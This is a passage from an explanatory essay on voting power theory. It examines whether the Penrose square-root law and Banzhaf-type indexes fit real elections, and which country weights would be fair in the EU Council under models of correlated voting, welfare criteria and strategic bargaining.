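"Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work" (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tests the square-root law on US and European elections, leaving out contests in which the loser had less than 10 per cent. If citizens voted independently and were equally likely to choose either side, the typical winning margin, as a share of the vote, would shrink as n to the power −0.5, where n is the number of voters. In every group of elections, the curve of margin against n was nearly flat, and the best exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5. The paper puts the exponent at roughly −0.1, which means that the chance of one vote deciding the result falls as about n to the power −0.9. It concludes that weights proportional to population are "basically fair", while square-root weights are unfair to voters in large jurisdictions.

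The scarcity of ties is also evidence against random voting. Gelman and colleagues reported in 2002 that, of about 20,000 contested elections to the US House over a century, none ended in a tie and about 500 were decided by fewer than 1,000 votes. If 200,000 people had voted in each election by tossing coins, about 97 per cent would have been that close, and about 36 would have been exact ties.

The frequency of close results gives an estimate of a voter's chance of deciding an election. The gap was under 1,000 votes in 2.5 per cent of the elections. For a given turnout, about 1,000 such gaps are possible, counting leads for either side, so each occurred on average about once in 40,000 elections. If 200,000 people voted at random, a voter's chance of deciding would be 1 in 560.

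Gelman and colleagues show that recounts and court disputes, as in Florida in 2000, hardly change the probability that one vote affects who wins. Suppose a candidate's chance of being declared the winner rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the true count moves through a disputed zone 1,000 votes wide. An extra vote within the zone adds only a thousandth to that chance, but the count is about 1,000 times as likely to fall in the zone as on any one number within it, so the two effects roughly cancel.

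A voter's influence in a presidential election depends on more than the margin. A vote in Utah is very unlikely to matter, because if the national contest is close, Utah will be safely Republican. Gelman, King and Boscardin had earlier accounted for such differences by estimating the chance of a decisive vote from forecasts for elections between 1952 and 1992. This chance varied little with state size and was slightly higher in the smallest states, which have at least three electoral votes however few people live there. Banzhaf, by contrast, had concluded in 1968 that the Electoral College gave citizens of large states excessive power.

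These tests apply imperfectly to the EU Council because they use contests between parties, whereas the Council votes on proposals that citizens mostly never vote on. This difference probably doesn't make the square-root law fit the Council any better. Parties adjust their programmes to win, which should pull elections towards 50 per cent, but nobody adjusts a draft regulation to split each country's population evenly.

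More recent studies cover many more elections. In *Universal Statistics of Competition in Democratic Elections*, Pal, Kumar and Santhanam (2024) found, in data from 34 countries, that suitably scaled margins follow the same pattern in small and large elections. The Santa Fe Institute's *A universal pattern in electoral margins* reports that the relationship between turnout and margin did not depend on the number of voters, from municipal elections to national ones. In *Voter Turnouts Govern Key Electoral Statistics* (2025), the three physicists reported a similar result for Indian elections, from single polling booths to parliamentary constituencies. Their "random voting model" differs from the coin-tossing model. The results fit the earlier finding, but they are less direct evidence than the fitted exponents, since scaling can remove a difference between small and large electorates.

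### Why large electorates are not much closer

Voters respond to the same events, so their votes are not independent. A recession or a scandal moves opinion across a whole country, and other events move it within a region or a town. These swings do not average out as the electorate grows, because they push many people in the same direction.

Gelman and colleagues checked this explanation by removing the swings from the presidential data. For each election, they shifted the votes in all 435 congressional districts by the same amount to make the national result a tie. They then assigned the districts at random to imaginary states of the same sizes as the real ones. The imaginary Alabama of 1960, for example, consisted of nine districts from anywhere in the country. The best exponent for these imaginary states was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that the square-root law requires.

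The simulation also shows that the law can hold even if citizens don't all vote independently. The reshuffling kept each district whole, so people within a district still resembled each other. The law would also hold if citizens voted in groups of 1,000 who always agreed, with each group tossing one coin. The margin would then have a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points in a country of a million, which looks fairly realistic, and 0.32 points in a country of 100 million.

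The evidence against the square-root law is that margins shrink very little from small to large electorates, which means that a large country does not behave like a collection of many independent small ones. Wide margins alone do not refute the law.

### The defence of equal combinations

Supporters of the measure do not claim that people vote at random. Leech (2003), in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, calls the assumption "patently false" as a description of how anyone votes, and notes that Shapley, Shubik, Banzhaf and Coleman all separated formal power from behaviour. He was replying to Max Albert's argument that the theory was a branch of probability theory that political scientists could ignore.

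Leech starts from the right of every member of a voting body to vote either way on every proposal, whatever the others do. The rules therefore permit every combination of votes, and counting the combinations in which a voter can change the result describes the power the rules give that voter. On this view, the measure does not depend on how often each combination occurs, so evidence about real elections cannot refute it.

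Leech also says that if designers used observed behaviour to set weights, France might get a smaller weight because it often voted with Germany, and Britain a larger one because it often voted alone. This would seem arbitrary and give no guidance on the weight of a new member. He would rather base weights on principles that apply to all countries and citizens alike.

In *A Priori Voting Power* (2003), Felsenthal and Machover compare equal power under the rules to equality before the law, which does not guarantee equal outcomes. They add that ignorance of a council's distant future is real, not just assumed. They therefore consider treating all combinations of votes as equally likely the best available way to estimate even actual long-term power, though not an accurate one.

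Albert had objected that ignorance does not single out this assumption, since one could just as well treat every *number* of yes votes as equally likely, which leads to a quite different distribution. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *The voting power approach*, replied with the example of 20 voters, who can split evenly in 184,756 ways but can all vote yes in only one. They argue that someone who knew nothing about the voters or the proposal would be irrational to give both events the same odds, and should instead treat each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of votes as equally likely. This is the *principle of insufficient reason*, by which possibilities are equally probable if one has no reason to prefer any of them. They concede that the principle can lead to contradictions when there are infinitely many possibilities, but regard it as safe for a finite list.

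The betting argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose 19 of 20 voters have said yes. If all combinations of votes are equally likely, the chance that the last voter also says yes is still one half. If all numbers of yes votes from 0 to 20 are equally likely, it is 20/21. Someone who knows nothing about a proposal does not know whether it is popular, and 19 yes votes are a strong sign that it is. Treating all combinations as equally likely means being certain, before the vote, that some people's votes reveal nothing about how others will vote.

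### Treating voters equally

Gelman and colleagues reply to Leech that a model can treat all voters the same without making every combination of votes equally likely. It can allow people in the same town or country to vote alike more often than chance. Depending on how strong that tendency is, a voter's chance of deciding the outcome can fall as 1/√n, as 1/n or at any rate in between. Random voting is one such model, and it did not fit any of the elections they examined.

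They accept ignoring temporary political facts. For example, nobody proposes giving Utah and Massachusetts extra electoral votes because their results are so predictable. But they think it is wrong to ignore a pattern that appears in every electoral system they looked at, and they want supporters of a rule to show that it is realistic on average.

This seems the better argument about citizens. Leech's example of France and Germany concerns ties between particular countries, which a constitution has good reason to ignore. But fellow citizens tend to vote together in every country, and allowing for this favours no country except through its size. A designer behind the veil of ignorance can expect the French to lean one way or the other in thirty years without knowing which way.

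Leech's appeal to rights does not settle the matter either. One can count combinations without assuming anything about their probability, but the square-root law uses the counts to compare influence across electorates of different sizes. That comparison assumes that a combination in one electorate matters as much as another, which is the point in dispute.

Machover (2007) points out in *Discussion topic* that critics of the independence assumption also face a problem, because the chance of being pivotal may no longer measure influence when voters are not independent. In an example by George Wilmers, five people decide by simple majority but never split three to two, and the other 12 combinations are equally likely. A voter is pivotal only when the other four split two to two, which would make the full vote three to two, so the measure is zero for all five. Yet it would be absurd to say that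 none of them has any influence. Machover shows that counting how often people get their way fails too, because a null player who happens to share a dictator's opinions would appear as powerful as the dictator. He suspects that the theory's concept of power may be too individualistic for voters who influence each other.

This objection weakens the 1/n rule less than Wilmers's example suggests. In the model behind the rule, voters choose independently once p is fixed, so a citizen's chance of being pivotal equals how much the chance of passing would rise if that citizen switched from no to yes. This remains true after averaging over the possible values of p. The objection still applies to real electorates, where people also persuade each other.

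Ingham and Kolodny point out that a measure that ignores preferences also cannot identify a persistent minority, a group that loses vote after vote. It gives that minority's members the same score as everybody else. Banzhaf accepted this when he said that a Republican in a solidly Democratic state had no complaint against the voting rule.

### Between the square root and 1/n

In later models, a little agreement among citizens is enough to upset the square-root law. Kirsch describes a "collective bias", a number Z between −1 and 1 that varies from proposal to proposal. Each citizen votes yes with probability (1 + Z)/2, so Z is the yes side's expected lead as a share of the votes. A proposal and its opposite are equally likely to come up, so positive and negative values of Z are equally likely.

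In this model the correlation between any two citizens' votes is the average of Z². If the typical lead is 5 percentage points, the correlation is 0.0025, which would be hard to notice between two neighbours. But in a country of a million people, coin tossing alone would produce a typical lead of only 0.1 points, so the common bias accounts for nearly all of the margin. The two effects would be equally large if the correlation were about one in a million, or one in 100 million in a country of 100 million.

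If the range of Z is the same in all countries, the expected margin in votes between the two sides grows in proportion to the population, as under the 1/n rule. But larger countries may be less uniform, so a single church or party sways a smaller share of the public. In Kirsch's model, the range of Z shrinks in proportion to the population to the power −α. If α is below one half, the expected margin grows as the population to the power 1 − α. If α is above one half, it grows as the square root of the population.

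Toth (2022), in *Probabilistic Voting Models with Varying Speeds of Correlation Decay*, works out what happens at and around the boundary, also for several countries whose citizens influence each other:

- If the common bias shrinks faster than 1/√n, large electorates behave as if everybody voted independently.
- If it shrinks at exactly that rate, the margin combines the bias with coin-toss noise of similar size.
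- If it shrinks more slowly, the bias determines the margin. Toth places real elections here, with margins that fall as n to a power between −0.1 and −0.2.

Gelman and colleagues (2002) arrange voters in a tree, in which people on nearby branches tend to vote alike. Swings then occur at every level, from the neighbourhood to the nation, so margins shrink as the electorate grows, but more slowly than 1/√n.

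In another model, which Kirsch takes from the physics of magnets, there is no outside influence, but each voter tends to side with the rest. A single number gives the strength of this tendency. When it is below 1, the square-root law still holds, but the expected gap is wider. At 0.75, for example, the gap is twice what coin tossing would give. When it is above 1, the gap grows in proportion to the population, and results quickly become lopsided. At 1.2, a typical vote would be about 83 to 17 per cent. Whether agreement among citizens refutes the law therefore depends on how the agreement arises and how far it spreads.

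Kirsch accepts that his bias model can reproduce all of Gelman, Katz and Bafumi's results, but he still prefers the square-root law for a constitution. One reason is that patterns of agreement change within a few years, while constitutions are meant to last. This is a good reason not to base each country's weight on its own measured correlation, but it does not justify assuming no correlation at all, since the elections that Gelman, Katz and Bafumi studied go back as far as 1896 and margins depended only weakly on size throughout. He also argues that churches, parties and unions are losing influence in Western countries, so citizens may be becoming more independent. Even so, the correlation would have to become extremely small before the square-root law applied to a country of millions. Finally, he argues that small countries need protection from large ones more than large ones need protection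 from small ones, which is a political judgement that does not depend on how citizens vote.

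## Which weights are fair if people of one country tend to agree?

If the square-root law does not fit real electorates, a council needs another way to set its weights. When people of the same country tend to agree, the fair weights depend on what the council is for, because different aims lead to different weights. The choice of aim hardly matters under the random voting model, where several aims all lead to square-root weights.

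### Three aims

For any proposal, let S be the number of citizens in the whole union who favour it minus the number who oppose it, and let Sᵢ be the same margin within country i. Let D be +1 if the council passes the proposal and −1 if it rejects it. Averages run over all the proposals that might come up. The designer of a council could aim for:

- *Equal influence.* A citizen's chance of deciding the national vote, multiplied by the country's chance of being pivotal in the council, should be the same for everyone.
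- *The highest expected satisfaction.* The average of D × S should be as large as possible. D × S is the number of people who like the council's decision minus the number who dislike it.
- *The closest match to a referendum.* Kirsch measures the mismatch by the *democracy deficit*, the average of (S − C)², where C is the total weight of the countries that vote yes minus the total weight of those that vote no.

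The same weights maximise satisfaction and minimise the democracy deficit if everyone has an equal stake, a proposal is as likely to come up as its opposite, and opinions in different countries are independent. The deficit is then a sum with one term per country. Country i's term is the average of (|Sᵢ| − wᵢ)², where |Sᵢ| is the country's margin and wᵢ is its weight. This is smallest when wᵢ equals the expected margin, the average of |Sᵢ|. These weights also maximise satisfaction because they minimise Felsenthal and Machover's majority deficit.

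When stakes are equal, minimizing the majority deficit is equivalent to maximizing satisfaction, although *On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) treats them as different aims. They are equivalent because D × S always equals |S| minus twice the majority deficit, and the voting rule does not affect |S|.

Matching a referendum as often as possible is a slightly different aim from maximizing satisfaction. Suppose a country of 10 million splits 5.25 million to 4.75 million on nine proposals out of ten and is unanimous on the tenth, while a country of 1 million is always unanimous. The large country's expected margin is 1.45 million, so it should decide if the aim is satisfaction. But when the two disagree, the small country sides with the popular majority nine times out of ten, so letting it decide would match a referendum more often.

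### Weighting countries by their expected margin

Barberà and Jackson prove a more general version of the rule for satisfaction, in which some people may care more strongly than others. A country's weight is the average net benefit to its citizens when the council decides the way their representative voted. If 62 per cent favour a proposal, 38 per cent oppose it and all care equally, the net benefit of passing it is 24 per cent of the population. A large country whose minister votes without regard to public opinion therefore deserves less weight than a small one whose minister follows it.

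The threshold is a separate question from the weights. If an unwanted change hurts people γ times as much as a wanted one helps them, the best threshold is γ/(γ + 1) of the total weight. The Nice Treaty's threshold of 73.9 per cent would be best if γ were about 3, and a threshold of 65 per cent would be best if γ were 1.86.

Barberà and Jackson divide each country into blocks, such as farmers or union members. People in the same block always agree, and different blocks are independent. If blocks are the same size in every country, larger countries have more of them, and when the number of blocks is large, the best weight grows with the square root of the population. If every country has the same number of blocks, larger countries have larger blocks, and the best weight is proportional to the population.

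If people agree in blocks of a million, Germany had 83 blocks and a weight of 7.3, and France had 59 and a weight of 6.2. Weights calculated this way explain 96 per cent of the variation in the Nice Treaty's weights, while weights proportional to population explain only 81 per cent. The draft Constitution's population test fits the assumption that every country has the same number of blocks. These comparisons show which assumption would justify each treaty, but they don't test whether either assumption is true. Barberà and Jackson think that even Malta has more than one block but that small countries have fewer than large ones, which suggests weights between these two cases.

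Kirsch's model of collective bias gives a similar range. If margins, as a share of the vote, scale as population to the power −0.1 or −0.2, as in the election data, the best weights scale as population to the power 0.9 or 0.8. Germany would then have about 50 to 90 times Malta's weight, compared with 12 times under square-root weights and a population ratio of about 140.

In Kirsch's other model, voters influence one another with a strength k, and the best weight for a country with n voters is

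> √(2n ÷ (π(1 − k))) if k is below 1, and C × n if k is above 1,

where C is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with k. With Gabor Toth, Kirsch later studied the two models further in *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit* (2021) and *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters* (2021).

If k differs between countries, the weights can become absurd. A country of 4 million with k = 1.2 should have about 1,100 times the weight of a country of 9 million whose citizens vote independently. No government would agree to that, and the rule would give more weight to countries whose citizens tend to agree.

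Anyone who still wants such weights has to estimate k. Ballesteros, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters*, choose the value at which the average squared margin in the model equals the average in past votes. The exact calculation becomes exponentially harder as the electorate grows, so Ballesteros, Naumkin and Toth (2025), in *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure*, replace it with an approximate formula that takes the same amount of computation for any population. When k is below 1, the average squared margin is roughly n/(1 − k), where n is the number of voters, so if the average is 4n, k is about 0.75.

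The approximate method cannot distinguish between values of k very close to 1, and real electorates probably have such values. In a country of a million voters, a typical lead of 5 percentage points would put k within half a per cent of 1.

### Equal influence or equal satisfaction?

Under random voting, equal influence and equal satisfaction are equivalent, because a citizen's chance of getting the preferred result is one half plus half of his or her influence. If people of one country tend to agree, they often get their way because their compatriots voted like them, so equal influence need not mean equal satisfaction.

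Beisbart and Bovens (2007), in *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules for boards of representatives*, study a utilitarian standard, under which average satisfaction should be as high as possible, and an egalitarian standard, under which satisfaction should be as equal as possible. If opinions within a country are uncorrelated, square-root weights do best on both. If everybody in a country agrees, the utilitarian standard requires weights proportional to population and the egalitarian standard requires equal weights. With perfect agreement, a citizen is satisfied exactly as often as the country gets its way, so equal satisfaction requires all countries to have equal power, whatever their populations.

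Equal influence leads to the opposite result. Where the 1/n rule holds, a country's power must be proportional to its population.

Equal satisfaction makes more sense as a limit on how far a council may go to maximize average satisfaction than as an aim on its own. A council that required unanimity would give every country equal power, but it would reject almost everything.

### An example with three countries

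Suppose a union has one large country with 9 million people and two small ones with 4 million each. The table compares three voting rules:

- *Any two:* each country has one vote, and two votes pass a proposal.
- *Large plus one:* the countries have 2, 1 and 1 votes, and three votes pass a proposal, so the large country needs one partner.
- *Large alone:* the countries have 9, 4 and 4 votes and decide by simple majority, so the large country is a dictator.

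Under "independent opinions", each citizen is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of everyone else. Under "shared opinions", the share of yes votes in each of the three countries is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100%, independently of the other two.

| | Any two | Large plus one | Large alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent opinions** | | | |
| Influence of a citizen of the large country (small country = 1) | 0.67 | 2 | Small countries have none |
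| Average number of people satisfied minus dissatisfied | 2,790 | 2,590 | 2,390 |
| Council contradicts a referendum | 16.8% | 20.4% | 24.1% |
| **Shared opinions** | | | |
| Influence of a citizen of the large country (small country = 1) | 0.44 | 1.33 | Small countries have none |
| Chance of getting one's way, large country | 62.5% | 68.8% | 75% |
| Chance of getting one's way, small country | 62.5% | 56.3% | 50% |
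| Average number of people satisfied minus dissatisfied | 4.25 million | 4.38 million | 4.5 million |
| Council contradicts a referendum | 17.6% | 16.2% | 14.8% |

If people's opinions are independent, the "any two" rule is the best of the three by every measure. The expected margins are about 2,390 people in the large country and 1,600 in each small one, a ratio of 3 to 2 to 2. Square-root weights have the same ratio, so any two countries can pass a proposal by simple majority.

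If people within each country tend to agree, the expected margins are 4.5 million, 2 million and 2 million, so the best weights for overall satisfaction are 9, 4 and 4. The large country then decides every vote, which also gives the fewest conflicts with a referendum. The rule "large plus one" comes closest to equal influence, although the match is rough because so few rules are possible with three countries. The rule "any two" comes closest to equal satisfaction.

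### Policies on a scale

Many decisions set an amount, such as the level of a tax, rather than accept or reject a proposal. Kurz, Maaser and Napel ask which weights give citizens equal influence over such decisions in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (2015). At both tiers, they apply the median model that Napel uses for the Shapley-Shubik index. The median citizen's favourite point becomes the country's position, and the council adopts the position of the weighted median country.

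In a country of n citizens, each has a 1/n chance of being the national median, whether or not compatriots tend to agree. Similarly, an extra voter who turns out on the left moves the median slightly to the left, and the shift is about half as big in a country twice as large. For citizens to have equal influence, each country's chance of being pivotal must therefore be proportional to its population.

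This does not always call for proportional weights, because where a country tends to stand on the scale also matters. Kurz and colleagues prove that with many countries, the ratio of two countries' chances of being pivotal approaches

> (w₁ × f₁) ÷ (w₂ × f₂)

where w is a country's weight and f is the height of the probability curve for its position, measured at the middle of the scale. If all citizens' favourite points are independent, the median of a larger population varies less, and f grows with the square root of the population. A country four times as large as another is therefore twice as likely to be found in the middle. It needs only twice the weight to be pivotal four times as often.

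So the square root reappears, but for a different reason. In Penrose's model, the disadvantage that a large country's citizens have at home grows only with the square root of the population. Here it grows in proportion to population, but the country's central position in the council partly offsets it. Kurz and colleagues found that the square-root rule does not hold in general for decisions with more than two but finitely many options.

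It also breaks down if countries differ even slightly. Suppose that a citizen's favourite point is the sum of a national component with variance H, which all compatriots share, and a personal one with variance G. If both follow bell curves, the variance of the country's position is approximately

> πG ÷ (2n) + H

The first term shrinks as the population grows, but the second does not. In the three-country example, the large country should have 1.5 times the weight of a small one if H is zero. If the standard deviation of the national component is only a thousandth of the personal component's, the ratio rises to 2.07. If the two are similar, it is practically 2.25, the ratio of the populations. Kurz and colleagues therefore call the assumption of independence "knife-edge".

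Once the national component dominates, the countries' positions all follow nearly the same distribution, so a country's chance of being pivotal is its Shapley-Shubik index. The target is therefore an index proportional to population, the standard that Petróczy and Csató apply to the present Council. With few countries, weights proportional to population may not achieve this. For the US states and the 28 EU members of the time, Kurz and colleagues found that weights chosen to produce the right index came much closer to equal influence than weights set to any power of population. The remaining inequality was about five times smaller for the United States and 20 times smaller for the EU.

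The proportional result also holds for thresholds above one half, unlike the square-root result. Both results assume that the median citizen's wishes decide the national position and that the issue fits on a single scale. Kurz and colleagues make no recommendation for the EU Council, but they raise the possibility of different weights for different subjects, with square-root weights for competition policy, where countries may differ little, and proportional weights for farming or fisheries, where they differ a lot.

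### Should weights rise less than proportionally?

Weights proportional to population let large countries win more often. Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Apportionment*, argue that this is a reason to reduce large countries' weights, even if compatriots agree strongly. They assume that citizens' satisfaction with a voting rule depends on how often its decisions match their wishes, and that each additional success adds less than the one before. Citizens of large countries, who already win often, therefore lose little satisfaction if they win slightly less often, while citizens of small countries gain more. Total satisfaction is highest if weights rise with population but less than proportionally, a pattern that EU politicians call *degressive proportionality*.

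In the example with shared opinions, suppose satisfaction is the square root of the chance of getting one's way. The total over all 17 million people is 13.46 million for "large plus one", 13.45 million for "large alone" and 13.44 million for "any two". The large country should therefore lose its dictatorship but keep its veto. If extra successes lose value faster, for example if satisfaction is minus 1 divided by the chance, "any two" comes first.

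This argument's main advantage over Penrose's is that it does not need citizens to be independent. But it needs an assumption about how quickly further wins lose value to people, and the differences in the example are tiny. Barberà and Jackson in effect assume that a tenth win is worth as much as the first. That seems reasonable if the decisions are unrelated, but less so if repeated losses make people doubt that they belong in the union.

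Henri Theil had derived square-root weights in another way in 1971, again without assuming independence. If a citizen's request succeeds with a probability proportional to the country's weight, the average number of attempts per success is inversely proportional to that weight. The average of this number over all citizens is smallest when weights are proportional to the square root of the population. The result concerns how easily citizens get a hearing, which is closer to the work of a member of parliament than to a minister's vote.

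### Opinions that cross borders

Weighting each country by its expected margin assumes that opinions in different countries are independent. If Spaniards and Portuguese tend to agree, Spain's vote is also evidence of what the Portuguese want, and the best rule may not be weighted voting with fixed weights. Fleurbaey showed in 2009 that the best rule can still be described with weights, but that these depend on which countries vote yes. Beisbart and Hartmann (2010), in *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules under interstate utility dependencies*, consider this impractical, since ministers might have to look up the result in a list after voting.

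They instead simulated an EU in which groups of countries share some interests, and compared weights equal to various powers of the population. The earlier results for average and equal satisfaction were fairly stable, except mainly when the interests of different groups partly conflicted. Koriyama and colleagues read these simulations as showing that the results for perfect agreement within countries are robust, while those for independent citizens are not. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (Kirsch and Langner, 2012) also calculates the democracy deficit for voters who influence each other across borders.

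### What does choosing the wrong weights cost?

Kikuchi (2022), in *Welfare ordering of voting weight allocations*, compares any two sets of weights, not just the best one with the rest. The model assumes many countries, a simple majority, and margins that have the same distribution in every country as a share of its population. Expected satisfaction is then proportional to

> c = sum of (population × weight) ÷ √(sum of squared populations × sum of squared weights)

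The number c is 1 if weights are proportional to population, and smaller otherwise. The majority deficit and the probability of contradicting a referendum both fall as c rises, so all three measures rank the weights in the same order.

For the populations of the 27 EU countries, c is about 0.93 with square-root weights and 0.60 with equal weights. If every yes share is equally likely in each country, the council's decision would differ from the result of a referendum about 17 per cent of the time with proportional weights, 20 per cent with square-root weights and 32 per cent with one vote per country. These figures are approximate, because the EU's few large countries make the council behave like a much smaller one.

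The same calculation works for citizens who vote independently, with the square roots of the populations in place of the populations. Proportional weights then give 93 per cent of the satisfaction that square-root weights would. Choosing between the two on the wrong assumption about citizens therefore loses about 7 per cent of expected satisfaction, whichever assumption is wrong. Equal weights lose about 17 per cent if citizens vote independently and 40 per cent if they share opinions.

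## Does the measure tell us anything about how governments decide?

Ministers in the EU Council held 97 public votes between July 2025 and July 2026, and no proposal failed, according to von Ondarza (2026), *A year of Council votes*. The arguments about fair weights, by contrast, treat a council vote as a contest that either side could win. All governments agreed in 52 of the votes, and in another 19 some abstained but none voted against. The other 26 had at least one vote against, and 14 of those had two or more. This was a divided year by the Council's standards, since 73 per cent of the votes had no vote against, compared with up to 90 per cent in some earlier years.

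If every government decided by tossing a coin, the Council would pass about 13 per cent of proposals, so roughly 84 of the 97 would have failed. All 27 governments would vote yes on about one proposal in 134 million.

Defeats are missing from the record because a formal vote comes at the end of a negotiation. Governments rewrite a proposal until enough of them support it, and a proposal that never gains enough support normally never comes to a vote. The record also leaves out votes that ministers hold in private.

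Such a record cannot show how much power each country has. A blocking minority needs at least four states, so when no more than two withheld their support, no single government could have changed the result by voting differently. A government uses its power earlier, while the text is still being negotiated. A government that got what it wanted then votes yes, but so does one that had no influence and happens to like the outcome.

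Cyprus, Ireland, Lithuania and Luxembourg never abstained or voted against a proposal, while Germany did so seven times. If we measured power by how often governments got the result they voted for, Luxembourg would rank above Germany. Von Ondarza credits the four small states' diplomacy. That may be right, but governments that had given up on changing the text would have voted the same way.

Other votes reflected domestic politics. Austria abstained 12 times, Belgium nine times and Bulgaria eight times, because of coalition quarrels or government crises. France failed to support two proposals in these thirteen months, after only three in more than 1,500 votes over the previous fifteen years. The voting rule had not changed since 2017, so it cannot explain why France disagreed more often. Preferences and tactics can explain it, but the Penrose-Banzhaf measure leaves both out, so counting unanimous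 or close votes cannot confirm or refute the measure.

### Judging a rule or predicting a vote

Albert attacked the theory on this point in 2003, calling it "measurement without theory" because it neither predicts nor explains what voters do.

Felsenthal and Machover replied that the theory mainly serves people who design voting rules. Albert had also objected that equal power is not always fair, since nobody expects a small shareholder to have as much say as a large one. Felsenthal and Machover answered that the theory shows which weights produce a given distribution of power, equal or unequal, but does not prescribe how much power each voter should have.

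They also described a situation in which the measure is useful for making a decision. An outsider will gain €1 million if a proposal passes and lose €1 million if it fails. The outsider knows the voting rule but nothing about the voters, and one member offers to sell its vote. In the body of five with 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, A's measure is 11/16. Without the sale, A is treated as equally likely to vote yes or no, so buying a certain yes raises the chance of passing by half of 11/16. Passing rather than failing is worth €2 million to the outsider, so A's vote is worth 11/16 of €1 million, or €687,500.

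Leech added that the study of voting power includes methods for measuring empirical power. List (2003), in *The voting power approach: a theory of measurement*, agreed with Albert that the theory makes no claims that observation could prove false. He defended it as a method of measurement that other theories, about facts or values, can use.

Felsenthal and Machover did not concede even that much, and pointed to their own prediction. In 2001 they calculated that the Nice Treaty's rule would give a 27-member Council extremely little power to act, and predicted that it would tend towards "immobilism" unless governments lowered the threshold considerably. Governments left the threshold almost unchanged until 2014. The 1,500 votes in which France took part average about a hundred a year, and the first years of that period fell under the Nice rule. The latest figure, 97 votes in thirteen months,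 is slightly below that average. The Council therefore does not seem to have been much less productive under the Nice rule, although one cannot tell from vote counts how many drafts governments dropped or watered down.

### Who writes the proposal?

Garrett and Tsebelis made a more specific criticism in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999). They argued that power indices either leave out what governments want or include it in ways that give unstable results, and that no index could capture the strategic side of the EU's procedures, especially the advantage of making the proposal. Some defenders of the indices accepted that the calculation leaves out the EU's institutions. Garrett and Tsebelis replied in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999) that this omission was enough to condemn the whole approach.

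For example, suppose the body of five votes on a tax that an outside commission proposes. There is no tax now, and everyone prefers rates closer to their own favourite. A wants 10 per cent, B wants 4 and the three small members want 1.

- If the commission wants 6 per cent, it proposes 6. A and B both prefer this to no tax, so it passes with 55 votes. Both are pivotal, but the commission gets exactly the rate it wanted, and would still get it if A or B had wanted slightly more or less.
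- If the commission wants 9 per cent, it has to settle for 8, the highest rate that B likes no less than zero. B's wishes now determine the tax, although A's Penrose-Banzhaf measure is more than twice B's.

Napel and Widgrén (2011), in *Strategic vs. Non-strategic Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers*, built these features into a model of the EU's consultation procedure. The Commission makes a proposal, which the Council can accept by qualified majority, amend only by unanimity, or reject. The European Parliament gives a non-binding opinion. The model randomly places the status quo and the favourite points of the Commission and each government on a scale of policies. A government's strategic power is the probability that a small shift in its favourite point would change the resulting law. Napel and Widgrén estimated this from a billion random draws for the 27 members of 2009, including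 the United Kingdom.

The result depends on what the Commission wants. In one version, its favourite point is independent of the governments' favourites. In the other, each commissioner shares the views of the government that chose him or her, and the Commission adopts the median view, which is also the Council's median. The table shows shares of power under the present voting rule.

| Country | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik | Strategic: independent Commission | Strategic: Commission at Council's median |
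|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 11.46% | 15.46% | 15.42% | 17.69% |
| Poland | 5.56% | 6.61% | 6.59% | 7.19% |
| Netherlands | 3.50% | 3.25% | 3.27% | 3.13% |
| Malta | 1.58% | 0.75% | 0.76% | 0.28% |

With an independent Commission, the Shapley-Shubik index is within 1 per cent of every country's strategic share. The normalised Banzhaf index is much further off, giving Germany a quarter less than its strategic share and Malta about twice its share. Only the Shapley-Shubik index is therefore a good approximation in this case, although Kovács and colleagues summarise the study as showing that traditional indices in general are. The Shapley-Shubik index fits partly because Napel and Widgrén place policies on a scale, as the median interpretation of that index does.

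If the Commission's position is at the Council's median, even the Shapley-Shubik index gives Malta nearly three times its strategic share. Small countries are mostly pivotal as the 15th state to support a proposal, when their position is near the middle of the scale. A government in the middle usually prefers a centrist Commission's text to the status quo, so the Commission can pass the text it wants, as in the first tax example. Germany is more often pivotal through the population test, when its position is further from the centre and the Commission has to make concessions.

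The move from the Nice rule to the present one raised every country's Penrose-Banzhaf measure, and the sum of the measures went from 0.42 to 1.71. In the strategic model, however, the chance that some government's position affects the law stayed just under 30 per cent with an independent Commission and fell from 35 to 25 per cent with the Commission at the median. In the median case, the Commission's own chance of determining the law rose from 20 to 46 per cent. A lower threshold makes laws easier to pass, mainly because the Commission can get what it wants with fewer concessions.

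Adding the Commission to the standard calculation does not fix this. If it is treated as a 28th member whose consent is needed unless the Council is unanimous, every country's Penrose-Banzhaf measure halves and the shares stay practically the same. The calculation then includes the Commission's veto but not its power to choose the text.

Consultation now applies mainly to competition law. For the procedure that produces most EU laws, in which Parliament must agree, Napel and Widgrén found in 2009 that strategic shares were again close to the Shapley-Shubik index. They warn against assuming that the two will be close under other rules.

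### Dividing money

When members bargain over money, their expected gains may depend on how many votes they have rather than how likely they are to be pivotal. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001), in *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting*, analysed the kind of bargaining that Napel uses to justify the nucleolus, in which a randomly chosen proposer buys the cheapest winning coalition. A member with two votes cannot charge more than two one-vote members charge together, because proposers would buy those members' votes instead.

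The table applies the model to the early Council, using the authors' figures.

| | Votes, 1958 | Normalised Banzhaf, 1958 | Bargaining share, 1958 | Votes, 1973 | Normalised Banzhaf, 1973 | Bargaining share, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 23.5% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 17.2% | 16.7% | 17.0% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 11.8% | 14.3% | 11.9% | 8.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
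| Luxembourg | 5.9% | 0% | 4.8% | 3.4% | 1.6% | 3.5% |

On this account, Luxembourg lost from the 1973 enlargement, as its falling share of the votes would suggest, and the paradox of new members disappears. But Luxembourg's expected 4.8 per cent of the money in 1958 comes entirely from its one-in-six chance of making the proposal, because no other proposer ever needs its vote. As proposer, it would pay the others 71 per cent and keep 29. In the real Community the Commission made the proposals, so Luxembourg could not have gained this way.

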